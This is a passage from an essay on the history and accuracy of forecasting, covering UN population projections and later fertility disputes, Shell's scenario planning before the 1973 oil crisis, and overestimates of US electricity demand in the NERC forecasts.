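For most of its history the Division dealt with this uncertainty by choosing several values of *F*. Each country had high, medium and low variants, and a constant one in which fertility did not change. In recent revisions the low variant is half a child per woman below the medium one, according to Capital Group's *How population decline could upend the global economy*. Keilman writes that users mostly took the medium variant as the best guess, whatever the Division called it.

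The variants did not show how likely a given future was. The town council that wanted a 75 percent chance of enough school places could learn from them what would happen if women had half a child more, but not whether the chance of this was one in three or one in fifty. A single country's fertility can easily drift that far from its expected path, but nearly every country's fertility is much less likely to drift that far in the same direction at once. The band between the high and low variants was also less reliable than it seemed. Keilman (1997), in *The Accuracy of the United Nation's World Population Projections*, cites an earlier check of 21 projected world totals, in which the true figure fell outside the band 16 times.

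Statisticians had published probabilistic projections for the United States and Finland in the 1990s, but these relied on long runs of good data, which many UN members lacked. In the 2010s the Division adopted a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates each country's fertility path from its own history and the pattern across all countries, and gives more weight to the shared pattern where the country's records are thin. A computer draws many possible fertility paths for each country and projects the population from each with the cohort-component method. The middle result is the median projection, and the range that holds 95 percent of the results is a prediction interval. In the 2019 revision, the median for 2100 was 10.9 billion people, with an interval of 9.4 to 12.7 billion.

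With such a model, the Division can estimate how likely the world's population is to stop growing this century. When the Division released the 2024 revision, its head, John Wilmoth, put the chance at about 80 percent, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion*. The variants could only show that growth would end under some assumptions and continue under others.

The probabilities still depend on the model, and a small change in its inputs can reverse the main conclusion. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) reports that the 2019 revision projected a population still growing slowly in 2100, while the 2022 revision projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s.

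Academics had probabilistic forecasts before the UN did, which fits the explanation based on tools and ideas fairly well. The UN's needs seem to have affected which version of the method it could use, since one that worked only for Finland would not have met them.

### How accurate the projections were

In 1958 the UN projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000. National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by an American scientific advisory body, compared this with an estimate of 6.06 billion and found it 3.6 percent too high. The 1968 projection was about 7 percent too high, and no other UN projection in the comparison missed by more than 4 percent. (RAND's 1964 panel, relying on experts' opinions, was about a billion too low for the same year.)

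These percentages make the projections look a little better than they were, because the world's population was already more than half of the 2000 total when the demographers started. The 1968 projection was that the world would add 3.2 billion people between 1965 and 2000, and it added about 2.7 billion. Projected growth, which was the uncertain part, was nearly a fifth too high.

A fairer test is to compare the demographers' forecasts with a simple extrapolation. The National Research Council did this by extending each country's recent growth rate. Over 20 years, forecasts by the UN and other agencies had about two-thirds as much error as the extrapolation, and a third as much as a forecast of no change. This makes the population record much better evidence of skill than Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations.

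Projections for single countries have been less accurate than those for the world. The average error, ignoring its direction, was just under 5 percent for projections five years ahead and 17 percent for those thirty years ahead. World projections are more accurate partly because overestimates for some countries cancel underestimates for others. The largest countries also get the most attention and have the smallest errors. Over 20 years, the average error was 4 percent for countries of at least 100 million people, which together hold about 60 percent of the world's population, and 19 percent for countries of under a million.

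Errors also partly cancel within countries. Demographers generally expected too many births and, outside Africa, too many deaths. In 15-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN overestimated the number of children under five by 12 percent and underestimated the number of people aged 80 and over by the same percentage. The total looks accurate, but a ministry that relied on the projections would have planned too many nursery places and too few nursing home places.

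The Commission's decision in 1947 to put counting first looks wise. Even in a projection's starting year, the population figure for the average country was off by about 3 percent. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, when demographers had expected 123 million. In projections five years ahead, errors in the starting population explain at least 60 percent of the bias. At thirty years they explain only about 10 percent, because the effects of wrong assumptions about births, deaths and migration accumulate. Forecasts improved during the 1950s and 1960s, but the National Research Council found little sign of improvement after that. Later projections for 2000 were more accurate mainly because they were made closer to that year.

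Notestein's figure of 3 billion was half the actual population in 2000. It implied that the population would grow by less than half a percent a year, when the actual average was more than 1.5 percent. Buettner writes that the attempt "failed spectacularly". Notestein did say "at least" 3 billion, which was correct, but he offered the number as a basis for planning, and a food ministry that relied on it would have been badly unprepared.

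This forecast was too low, which suggests that its audience's needs did not bias it. People who plan food supplies lose more from a forecast that is too low than from one that is too high, because a famine does more harm than a surplus. A forecast biased to suit them should therefore have been too high. The UN's first projections, in the early 1950s, were also too low, partly because they started from an estimate of China's population that was about 100 million too small. Poor data and an unexpectedly fast fall in death rates explain these errors well enough.

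### The campaign for family planning

From the 1950s, American foundations, and later governments and the World Bank, paid for programmes to spread contraception in poor countries. The UN's tables gave them a strong argument. The constant variant was especially useful because it showed a government what it would face if birth rates did not fall, though hardly any demographers expected them to stay the same. The St. Louis Fed's *Declining Birth Rates and Global Population Change* (2026) estimates that poor countries would have about 3 billion more people today if birth rates had not declined.

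Historians have shown that the campaign and the science were closely connected. In 1944 Notestein thought that fertility would come under control only after living standards, health and education had improved. Simon Szreter's *The Idea of Demographic Transition and the Study of Fertility Change* (1993) traces how leading American demographers, Notestein among them, came to argue within a few years that birth control programmes need not wait for development. This suited funders, who also did not want to wait. Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008) follows the funding and the programmes, some of which became coercive. Both histories are mainly about the theory and how people used it. The errors in the projections are better evidence of whether the campaign also altered the numbers.

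The UN overestimated fertility in both rich and poor countries, though a wish to alarm governments would explain overestimates only in the poor ones. For sub-Saharan Africa, where women had the most children, its long-range projections were somewhat too low. Statistical offices in Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom made the same errors in their national forecasts, projecting too many children and too few old people. Their governments needed the figures to plan schools and pensions and were not trying to lower birth rates. This suggests that the errors came more from the difficulty of the subject and the ideas forecasters shared than from the institutions that commissioned the forecasts.

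One comparison suggests otherwise. In 1972 the World Bank, then a keen supporter of family planning, made a forecast for 2000 that was on average 8 percent too high per country, while the UN's 1973 forecast was 4 percent too high. But the Bank's forecast covered only its member countries, and the gap soon narrowed. Over 20 years, the Bank's 1983 forecast was about 5 percent too high and the UN's 1984 forecast about 4 percent. A difference this small could easily come from the choice of countries or from disagreements about past data.

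An overestimate is also hard to interpret. Keilman cites a study that found that, after 1960, the UN overestimated growth in developing countries largely because China's growth slowed so quickly. China's government was by then pressing couples to have fewer children. If a warning from the UN or anyone else leads a government to cut births, the projection behind the warning will look biased afterwards.

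The Division's leaders have not consistently pushed for lower birth rates either. C-Fam, a campaign group that opposes abortion and usually criticizes the UN, reports that Wilmoth advised governments against trying to reduce fertility. He argued that this would have little effect because so many young people were already alive.

### Where fertility settles

The present dispute is about what happens after the transition. The theory said that fertility would fall but gave no reason for it to stop at any particular level. For a long time the UN assumed, as many demographers did, that countries with low fertility would end up at about 2.1 children per woman, the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. Eberstadt and Norrick (2026) write in *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?* that the profession held this assumption for many decades and that events have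 now refuted it.

The UN's use of 2.1 is explained more simply by demographers' lack of a theory of low fertility than by the UN's own interests. Projected fertility had to level off somewhere, and replacement was the obvious place. The number did let the UN treat all members alike and avoid telling any government that its nation would dwindle away. But the UN has shown no great reluctance to deliver that message. On its own figures, 64 countries and territories had passed their peak population by 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*.

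In the UN's defense, it has dropped the uniform assumption, and the Bayesian model lets each country settle at its own level, which may be well below 2.1. There is also evidence for some recovery in fertility. When women postpone having children, the fertility rate falls for a while and then partly recovers as the postponed births arrive. In Europe, it rose from 1.4 children per woman in the late 1990s to 1.6 in the late 2010s.

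The critics reply that the model's fertility projections are still too high. In the 2019 revision, fertility in every region ends the century between 1.7 and 2.1 births per woman. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) covers 44 populations that now have fewer than 1.5 births per woman. In the UN's median projections, nine of them return to at least 1.5 by 2038. In the study's model, which was trained on past fertility records, fertility in these populations rises slightly on average, but none reaches 1.5 by then.

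The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) go much further in *Terra Incognita*. They studied fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950 and separated a common worldwide component from each country's own trend. The common component peaked in 1978, while 219 of the country trends are still falling and none is levelling off. They expect a small rebound from postponed births and little else, with fertility near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe.

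The gap between 1.7 children, the UN's 2019 figure for Latin America in 2100, and 1.2 compounds over generations. At a fertility rate of *F*, each generation is roughly *F*/2.1 times as large as the one before. After five generations, or about 150 years, a rate of 1.7 leaves a generation 35 percent as large as today's, and a rate of 1.2 leaves one 6 percent as large. Spears, Vyas and colleagues note in *Long-term population projections* (2023) that projections beyond 2100 are rare and that earlier ones did not quantify a return from low fertility to replacement. Such a return would end the decline, so leaving it out largely determines the projected result.

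The two forecasts for this century already differ widely. The UN's latest revision, from 2024, has the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) reports that the 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the one projected a decade earlier. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Their most direct evidence, reported by Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, is that women in 37 countries with recent data had 1.65 million fewer babies than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent.

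This is a large error for a projection only a few years old, and births can be checked much sooner than a population total. But the shortfall does not yet show whether the world figure is wrong. It implies that the UN had expected about 18 million births in these countries, roughly a seventh of the world's total, and countries that publish birth statistics promptly are unlikely to be typical. Africa, where the UN expects much of the growth, has some of the poorest records.

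The claim that humanity has fallen below replacement is even harder to check. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the worldwide replacement level at about 2.20 children per woman, higher than in rich countries because more children die young in poor ones. The world's fertility rate was 2.24, according to UN figures cited by the IMF's magazine, F&D (2025). The difference of 0.04 is too small to measure reliably worldwide. Fernández-Villaverde has dated the fall below replacement to 2023, in an interview with Thompson (*The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*), and to 2025, in *The Luxury of Children* (2026).

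The UN had already published a path close to the economists' forecast. According to Capital Group, the low variant in the 2022 revision peaked at 8.9 billion in 2053. In the UN's 2019 probabilistic projections, the lower bound of the 95 percent interval for 2100 was 9.4 billion, but a population that peaks at 9 billion in the 2050s and then shrinks will be well below that by 2100. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, the old variants included the true path without giving it a probability, and the new method gave it a probability that was much too low.

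They would also have found an error in the same direction as in the 1960s and 1970s, when the UN's projections were also too high. An overestimate then helped people campaigning against population growth. Today many governments worry that too few children are being born, and an overestimate falsely reassures them. The political pressure has largely reversed but the projections are still too high, which is hard to explain if the customers' wishes were causing the error. Demographers would make the same mistake in both periods if they expected fertility to stop falling sooner than it does.

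## Shell and the oil crisis of 1973

Unlike a demographer, who can already count many of the people who will be parents in twenty years, an oil company cannot count the barrels that foreign governments will agree to sell. In the early 1960s this uncertainty hardly seemed to matter at Royal Dutch Shell, an Anglo-Dutch group of about 300 companies. Demand for oil rose every year, the Middle East supplied oil cheaply, and planning mostly meant having enough tankers and refineries ready in time.

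In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computerized system that extended past trends to plan the group's cash flow six years ahead. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), by two former Shell employees, explains why top managers lost faith in it. Shell had to commit money for much longer than six years, and even within the six years the system got a lot wrong. Shell shut it down in the early 1970s.

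The trends could also break for a reason that did not appear in past sales records. Western companies pumped Middle Eastern oil under concessions from early in the century, which let them decide how much to produce. These contracts were beginning to expire, and some governments had taken over the oil fields. In 1960, five oil-producing countries founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) to gain more control over their oil. In early 1971, the companies agreed in Tehran to pay the Gulf producers more in exchange for five years of stable terms. Shell now needed to know what those governments would do when the agreement ran out.

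### Two worlds for the year 2000

Jimmy Davidson, an economist in Shell's exploration division, began looking further ahead in 1965. He gave Ted Newland, a former air force pilot who had overseen Shell's business in Nigeria, a small office in London and told him to think about the future. Newland had little guidance, but Shell had a model to copy. Its executives had learned that their rival Exxon was working with Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute, according to Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017).

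In 1967 Newland and Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, took part in an institute exercise that looked ahead to the year 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) describes the two main futures it produced. In the standard world, free trade and growth continued, raw materials did not run short, and multinational companies came to dominate world industry. Shell renamed this world the Belle Epoque, after the prosperous decades around 1900. In the World of Internal Contradictions, producing countries restricted supply, Western governments took control of energy, and the big oil companies declined as the coal companies had before them.

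Newland also wrote a longer study of Shell's prospects up to 2000. It projected that the world would need an extra 110 million barrels of oil a day by then, as Turnbull (2022) reports in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*. Newland doubted that the industry could supply so much without political conflict, and advised Shell to move into coal and nuclear power. Consumption rose by only about 40 million barrels a day, but the projection did not have to come true to serve Newland's purpose, which was to show that the trend behind it could not last.

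Shell joined another organization's exercise and adapted this way of working from it, because its own system could not deal with governments. This is better evidence that buyers choose among existing methods than that they create them.

Shell's planners had also tried probabilities. Michael Jefferson, who joined the scenario team in 1974, describes their work in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). A paper from January 1971 used subjective estimates of likelihood, and its highest prices were $2.75 a barrel by 1975 and $3.50 by 1985. Sir David Barran, who chaired the British half of the group, asked the planners what oil would cost after the Tehran agreement expired. Jefferson recalls giving him a guess of $10 to $12, but he published this recollection only after the outcome was known.

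Wack moved to London that year and presented three scenarios to Shell's executives in June. In one, demand kept growing and the producers' tax revenue tripled by 1975. In another, higher taxes and nationalism among the producers caused a crisis that slowed demand. In the third, coal and nuclear power eventually overtook oil. The executives did very little in response, understandably, since one of the scenarios allowed them to carry on much as before.

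### The fixed and the uncertain

Wack's next big presentation, in September 1972, concentrated on the crisis. His method began by separating what was already bound to happen from what was still open. He called the fixed parts predetermined elements. Burt and Wright, in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, quote him as defining these as "events that have already occurred but whose consequences have not yet unfolded". His favourite example was the Ganges. Anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has already fallen on the upper basin can forecast that the foothills will flood within two days and Benares about a week later.

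Shell's planners studied the position of each oil-producing government, as Nuno Luis Madureira describes in *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, a collection edited by Bösch and Graf (2014). For each country, they graphed the government's oil income, how much of it the government could usefully spend, how fast its reserves were shrinking, and how strong a reason it had to keep production high. Some countries, such as Saudi Arabia, had enormous reserves but already earned more than they could spend at home. Others needed all the income they could get but had too little oil to meet the growth in demand.

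A government that cannot spend its income has to invest it, and oil in the ground is also an investment. Suppose a barrel earns the government $2 today and a bank would pay 5 percent a year. After five years, the $2 would grow to $2 × 1.05⁵, or about $2.55. If the government expects a barrel to earn more than that by then, it does better to leave the oil in the ground. In general, waiting is more profitable if the expected price after *n* years is higher than *p*(1 + *r*)ⁿ, where *p* is today's price and *r* is the interest rate. The economist Harold Hotelling worked out this theory in 1931, but Madureira notes that economists largely ignored it until after the crisis.

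Production would therefore stop keeping up with demand, and the price would then rise sharply. Wack treated this as fixed, but he treated the date, and above all the response of companies and governments, as uncertain. He drew the possibilities as a river that divides into a delta. The main stream was the supply of energy, and it would split if a gap opened between supply and demand. Wack expected this around the time of an OPEC meeting planned for 1975, when the Tehran agreement was due to end.

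After the split, the river divided again, depending on whether private companies coped with the shortage alone, governments took over, or the two solved the problem together. Turnbull takes the drawing from a Shell report of October 1974, a year after the crisis began, so it may be tidier than what the managers saw in 1972.

That winter Shell circulated six scenarios in a book for its planners. In the crisis scenario, consuming countries respond too late, prices spiral upward and the producers nationalize the industry. In the "dirigiste solution", the governments of consuming countries subsidize energy companies, restrict consumption and encourage people to save fuel. Three of the six scenarios included a break in the price or supply of oil before 1980.

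None of the six scenarios had a probability. Newland and Wack knew that Kahn assigned likelihoods and that French *prospective* concentrated on what ought to happen, and they rejected both approaches. They required only that a scenario be plausible. At first Wack's team considered any story they could not rule out by logic, but this left far too many.

Shell had good reasons to choose stories over probabilities. The probabilistic paper of January 1971 had left out the outcome that mattered most, and no record of past cases could show how often oil producers join forces against their customers. Stories also suited Shell's organization, in which the managing directors ran the group by consensus as a committee and the national companies had a lot of independence. A manager who hears that a crisis has a 10 percent chance may forget about it, and one who hears 60 percent may argue about the number.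 Managers can consider a story without first agreeing on how likely it is. In this respect, Shell does seem to have shaped the method as its customer.

But the planners still made some probability judgments, since calling something predetermined gives it a probability close to 1. In May 1973 they went further and issued a report with a single crisis scenario. They admitted that it rested on an extreme assumption but urged governments to pay attention to it immediately. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, the planners by then considered business as usual implausible, which is a forecast even without a numerical probability.

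### What happened in October

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Ten days later the Gulf producers raised the price of oil without asking the companies, and the Arab producers then cut output and stopped selling to countries that supported Israel. By January the price was about four times what it had been before the war.

| Date | Source of the figure | Price per barrel |
|---|---|---|
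| January 1971 | highest price for 1975 in Shell's probabilistic paper | $2.75 |
| January 1973 | highest price in Shell's scenario book | $6.15 |
| May 1973 | worst case in a British government study | $9 |
| January 1974 | official price of Gulf oil | $11.65 |

Wack was right that the price would jump, and largely right about the reason. His team had seen that the governments with the most oil could sell less of it without suffering, which made the production cuts possible. Many Western analysts believed that the producers needed the money too much to cut output.

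The planners' date was wrong by about two years. This mattered little for Shell's main decisions, since a refinery approved in 1972 would have opened after the crisis either way. Their error on price was more serious, because the actual price was nearly twice the highest one in the scenario book. They also missed much of the economic damage. When Jefferson arrived in January 1974, he found the company's estimates of growth and inflation too optimistic. The planners had expected a break whether or not there was a war, which is hard to test because there was one.

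Another claim that the planners treated as nearly fixed was wrong. Their May 1973 report projected that world demand for oil would double by 1985. Demand in 1985 was only slightly higher than in 1973, because the price rises the planners were warning about led people to use less. The projection was useful as a description of the pressure building up in the market, but anyone who used it to decide how many refineries to build would have built far too many.

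### How much others could see

Others besides Shell expected trouble. BP also warned the British government, and in April 1973 James Akins, who ran the fuels and energy office at the US State Department, published an article on the coming oil crisis subtitled *This Time the Wolf Is Here*. Madureira names Akins, Wack and Newland as the people who came closest to foreseeing the shock. Akins spoke Arabic, knew the governments concerned, and worked out from recent history what they were likely to want, without writing scenarios. Yet he and Shell's planners expected almost the same prices, about $5 in 1975 and $7 or $8 in 1985, and both missed the sudden fourfold rise.

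Akins had a different employer and a different method from Wack, so comparing them suggests that knowing the producers and taking their interests seriously was what mattered. Scenarios may have helped Wack get others to consider this knowledge, but they were not necessary for acquiring it.

Most official forecasters in the West expected oil to cost between $3 and $4.50 in 1985, at 1971 prices, a view that critics at the time called rosy. The economist Morris Adelman argued that OPEC's members would compete with each other and drive the price down. There was public evidence against this. Libya had ordered companies to cut production by about a fifth in 1970, and Kuwait had capped its output after a parliamentary row over how much oil was left. Western companies saw the Libyan cuts as a bargaining tactic, and analysts attributed Kuwait's decision to uncertainty about its reserves.

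The war was much harder to foresee. Egypt disguised its preparations as an exercise, and the attack surprised even Israeli intelligence. A careful analyst could have predicted a large price rise in the 1970s, as a few did, but could hardly have predicted that it would come in October 1973. Shell's achievement is therefore more believable than the later legend, and less remarkable.

### Did the scenarios change Shell?

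In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) wrote that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s but then failed badly. He wanted scenarios to change how managers saw the world, not to forecast better, so that managers would recognize a new situation when it came. Shell's managing directors had already discussed a similar crisis when the 1973 one began. One member of the team remembered being congratulated on getting it right and replying that they were "personal trainers" rather than forecasters.

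Most people know this story from the business press, and Fosbrook shows how it got there. In 1989 the journalist Art Kleiner wrote an article about Wack for a New York publisher that was starting a line of business books. Napier Collyns, a former member of Wack's team then doing public relations for Shell, had suggested the subject. Kleiner later ghostwrote books by two other Shell planners, Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus, and worked on a bestseller by the management theorist Peter Senge that also praised Shell's scenarios. A reader who found the same account in all these places would think several witnesses agreed, although much of it came from Kleiner.

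Fosbrook points to two earlier, plainer accounts from Shell, articles published in 1979 and 1980, one by members of the planning staff and one by a managing director. They present scenarios as a practical tool for dealing with uncertain oil supplies and do not mention Wack. Fosbrook concludes that the link between the scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits is questionable. Wilkinson and Kupers, who are sympathetic to the method, concede that they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, still credit one of the scenarios with anticipating the tripling of oil prices.

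Fosbrook's evidence shows that journalists and consultants exaggerated the effect, but it doesn't show that there was none. Turnbull replies that Wack's own papers reveal an influence on the company. They record, for example, that Shell's leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. This is believable, although Wack had an obvious interest in recording it, and former Shell planners assembled the Oxford collection that holds the papers.

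The clearest case of scenarios affecting a large investment does Wack's team little credit. Davidson, by then head of planning for the whole group, later recalled that the work of Newland and his close colleagues had "resulted directly" in Shell's investment in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of an American company that was developing a new type of reactor. By 1981 it had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and it gave up its share. Shell had also begun to diversify in the 1960s, before most of the scenarios existed, so Davidson may have overstated their influence.

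Jefferson gives some more favourable examples. He says that he used scenarios to persuade Shell's chemicals planners that they were too optimistic about demand in the mid-1970s, and to discourage an expansion of its European refineries in 1981. If so, the scenarios saved Shell a good deal of money, but the only evidence is his own account. He also says that Wack and Newland paid too little attention to the danger of upheaval in the Middle East before the Iranian revolution of 1979, and prepared too late for the fall in oil prices that followed.

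The scenarios probably changed what Shell's leaders talked about, and perhaps how quickly they understood the crisis once it began. There is little evidence that the scenarios led to better investments. To show that they did, someone would have to compare Shell's decisions with those of companies that had the same information but no scenarios.

### Scenarios in Whitehall

Shell also used the scenarios to influence governments. The evidence for this is better, because much of it comes from state archives. In October 1971 Barran warned the prime minister, Edward Heath, of a coming energy crisis. So did Victor Rothschild, who had recently retired as Shell's head of research and now ran the Central Policy Review Staff, a small think tank inside the government. The Treasury and the trade department expected oil to get cheaper. Heath shelved Rothschild's first briefing for fear of confusing ministers,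 but in 1972 he let the think tank prepare its own report.

That report, finished in May 1973, had three scenarios called Easy, Scarce and Crisis, with oil at $3.75, $6 and $9 a barrel. Turnbull says the prices were similar to those Barran had mentioned to Heath in 1971. If that is right, Shell's chairman gave the prime minister a more alarming range than the company gave its own planners fifteen months later. Turnbull's account is weaker where it says Rothschild annotated a Shell report in November 1971, because according to Jefferson that report did not appear until May 1973.

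Shell wanted governments to encourage people to use less oil. Its planners reasoned that if consuming countries could save energy and switch to other fuels, producing countries would have less power over them. Governments would then be less likely to panic and take control of the industry. In the long run, the planners wanted prices to encourage new supplies and efficiency, and they argued that governments discourage both when they hold energy prices down.

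These ideas reached the civil service. A Shell employee on loan to the think tank wrote its study of energy conservation. In December 1973, during the crisis, Davidson came to Whitehall to present Shell's proposals, and the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk. The first draft of the conservation study concluded that saving energy would not solve the immediate crisis. The think tank had adopted Shell's framing of the problem, but this did little to prepare Britain for the winter of 1973.

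Andersson goes further and argues that the main purpose of the scenarios was to persuade. On this account, Shell was responding to two groups that said oil was limited. OPEC wanted the price to reflect that its members' oil would run out. The Club of Rome, an international group of industrialists, officials and scientists, had commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972) from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team used a computer model to project population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources to 2100, with equations linking them. In the model, if nothing important changed, growth would end in the twenty-first century, and population and industrial output would fall steeply.

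Wack read the book before publication and took a different approach. In the computer model the obstacle to growth was physical, while in Shell's scenarios it was political, and companies and governments could do something about it. British officials made the related criticism that the model left out the effect of prices, which rise when something is scarce and lead people to use less or find a substitute. An oil company has an obvious reason to prefer the political explanation, because it can then present itself as part of the solution, whereas it has to shrink if the world is running out of resources.

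The scenarios support Andersson on one important point. They repeatedly contrast a harmonious world of open markets with an unhappy one in which governments interfere. Wilkinson and Kupers say that Shell generally avoided good and bad futures because "there is nothing to learn in heaven", but the Belle Epoque looks very much like a good future and the World of Internal Contradictions like a bad one.

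The dates are less helpful to the argument. The two worlds came from the Hudson Institute in 1967, five years before *The Limits to Growth*, so Shell took over Kahn's preference for markets along with the method. When the two worlds returned in the 1974 scenarios, Shell's planners disagreed about which was more realistic. Wack and Newland took the Belle Epoque seriously, while most of their colleagues found the gloomier world more convincing. In arguing about this, they were trying to find out what would happen, whatever else they hoped to achieve. The scenarios for managers seem to have been mainly an aid to thinking, while the May 1973 report, addressed partly to governments, was much closer to advocacy.

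### A method for sale

In 1987 Schwartz, Collyns and several others founded the Global Business Network, a California consulting firm that wrote scenarios for large companies and taught them to write their own. Schwartz promoted a simple procedure in which a group picks the two uncertainties that matter most, such as whether energy will be cheap or expensive and whether governments or private companies will control it. The group combines them in a grid with four boxes and writes a story for each box. Wilkinson and Kupers say the procedure was never central to Shell's practice, although Wack had used such a grid for an early study of France's gas supply.

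The grid made scenarios much easier to sell, because a consultant could take managers through its four boxes in a few days, whereas Wack's team had spent years studying the oil producers. Kleiner reports in strategy+business that some practitioners complained the method had turned into a three- or four-day workshop, after which people went back to business as usual. Even so, 65 percent of companies in a survey by the consulting firm Bain expected to use scenario planning in 2011. The Global Business Network profited heavily from the technology boom but did not foresee the collapse of technology shares in 2000. Another consulting firm bought it and later went bankrupt.

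The consultants left out the hard part, which was finding out what was already fixed. Four stories made from two uncertainties can all be plausible without containing any knowledge of the subject. They also carry little risk for the seller, because if one resembles what happens, the client will remember it, and if none does, the consultant can say that scenarios are not predictions.

The lack of probabilities also creates a practical problem for the buyer. Suppose a new refinery will earn $100 million if oil stays cheap and lose $50 million if the price jumps. It is worth building if the chance of a jump is below two-thirds. A manager who has read a story about each future still has to judge whether the chance is below two-thirds. In the mid-1970s Shell usually offered three scenarios, and its managers tended to take the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 it normally offered two, so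 there was no middle one to choose, but managers still had to judge how likely each scenario was.

Some of this work can still be scored. A predetermined element is a definite claim, so Wack deserves credit for predicting the price rise, and Shell's planners should be marked down for the doubling of demand. A set of scenarios also has a range, and a price of $11.65 was well outside the range of the January 1973 scenarios. A planner could pass this test by making the range uselessly wide, so the test works only if the planner has to commit to a range narrow enough to affect a decision.

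No such score would test Wack's claim that scenarios make managers better prepared. That would require an experiment, which Shell was unusually well placed to run. It could have given the scenarios to a randomly chosen half of its national companies and compared the two groups' investments ten years later.

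## Electricity demand, from the 1970s to AI data centers

An electric utility has to generate power almost exactly when its customers use it, whereas Shell could store surplus oil or sell it abroad. The law also usually requires the utility to supply everyone in its area. A large power station takes five to ten years to plan and build and then runs for forty or more, so utilities forecast demand one or two decades ahead. For most of the twentieth century, the typical American utility was a private company with a local monopoly. A state regulator set its prices to cover its running costs and give its owners a set return on whatever they had invested in power stations and lines.

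This protects customers from monopoly prices, but it also rewards construction, which companies usually justify with a forecast of growing demand. In 1962 two RAND economists, Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, showed that a company under this rule tends to invest too much whenever the regulator allows a return higher than the cost of raising the money.

### Who pays for an idle power station

Suppose a utility with a million customers spends $1 billion of its shareholders' money on a power station. The regulator allows a return of 10 percent a year, and the shareholders could earn 8 percent on other investments of similar risk. In the first year the station earns them $100 million, which is $20 million more than they could have earned elsewhere. Customers also repay the cost of the station over forty years, at $25 million a year. If the forecast was too high and the station stands idle, the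 shareholders still receive their $100 million, and the average customer pays $125 that year for a station nobody needs. If a lower forecast had led the utility not to build the station, the shareholders would have missed the extra $20 million.

This depends on the regulator letting the utility charge customers for an idle station. Over forty years, as they pay off the investment, the extra return is worth about $175 million in today's money. If the regulator refuses, the shareholders lose the whole $1 billion. Building is therefore profitable on average as long as the chance of refusal is below about 15 percent.

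Planners also have a legitimate reason to err on the high side when forecasting demand. Suppose one spare megawatt costs $100,000 a year, and customers lose $10,000 for every megawatt-hour they want but cannot get. The spare megawatt pays for itself if it prevents ten hours of shortage a year. American planners are traditionally much more cautious and accept a shortage on only one day in ten years, because a blackout stops hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights at the same time.

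This is a good argument for spare capacity but a poor one for a high forecast, because utilities already add a reserve, often around 15 percent, to the peak demand they expect. If the forecaster has also raised the estimate to be safe, customers pay for the safety margin twice.

### The NERC fan

Until the early 1970s, overestimating electricity demand did little harm. Demand often grew by more than 5 percent a year, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, so a power station that opened too early was soon needed. The oil crisis of 1973 then raised fuel prices and slowed the economy, and electricity became more expensive after decades of getting cheaper.

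Utilities were slow to accept that demand growth had fallen. NERC, the reliability council they founded after a major blackout in 1965, published a demand forecast every year from 1974. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, report that these forecasts were too high and that NERC lowered its projected growth rate each year. On a chart, each forecast starts from the latest actual figure and rises less steeply than the one before, so together they look like an open fan.

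In the late 1970s, some utility forecasters still expected demand to grow about 6 percent a year over the next decade. Actual growth in the 1980s was about half that, according to NREL, a US government energy laboratory. For a utility with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts, growth of 6 percent a year would raise the peak to 17,900 megawatts after ten years, while 3 percent would raise it to 13,400, a difference big enough to justify four large nuclear reactors.

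All nine of NERC's revisions between its 1974 and 1983 forecasts were cuts, and this pattern is more revealing than any single error. A forecaster who uses all the evidence should be about as likely to revise a forecast up as down, because any predictable correction should already be in the forecast. If each revision had been like a coin toss, the chance of nine cuts in a row would have been one in 512. The forecasters evidently kept treating most of the slowdown as temporary.

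Utilities eventually canceled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. The worst case was the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency run by local public utilities. It started building five reactors, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. It had no shareholders, so the return on capital cannot explain its mistake. Fear of a shortage might explain it, since people blame public agencies for blackouts just as they blame private companies.

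Other explanations for the forecasting errors don't involve incentives. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a review of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, suggests that utilities did not expect the economy to slow and misjudged how long high prices would last or how strongly customers would respond to them. Building new stations probably made the errors worse, because utilities passed the cost on to customers and the higher prices reduced demand further.

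The United Nations, which had no power stations to justify, made a similar error. A column for BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that a UN forecast of world electricity demand from the 1950s was 7 percent too low for 1975 and almost 49 percent too high for 2000. The figure for 2000 was too high because the UN expected growth to stay closer to its postwar rate than it did. Extrapolation alone can therefore produce a large overestimate. It is a less convincing explanation for the forecasts of the late 1970s. By then the slowdown had been visible in the utilities' own sales for years, and the reward for building may well have made them slower to learn from it.

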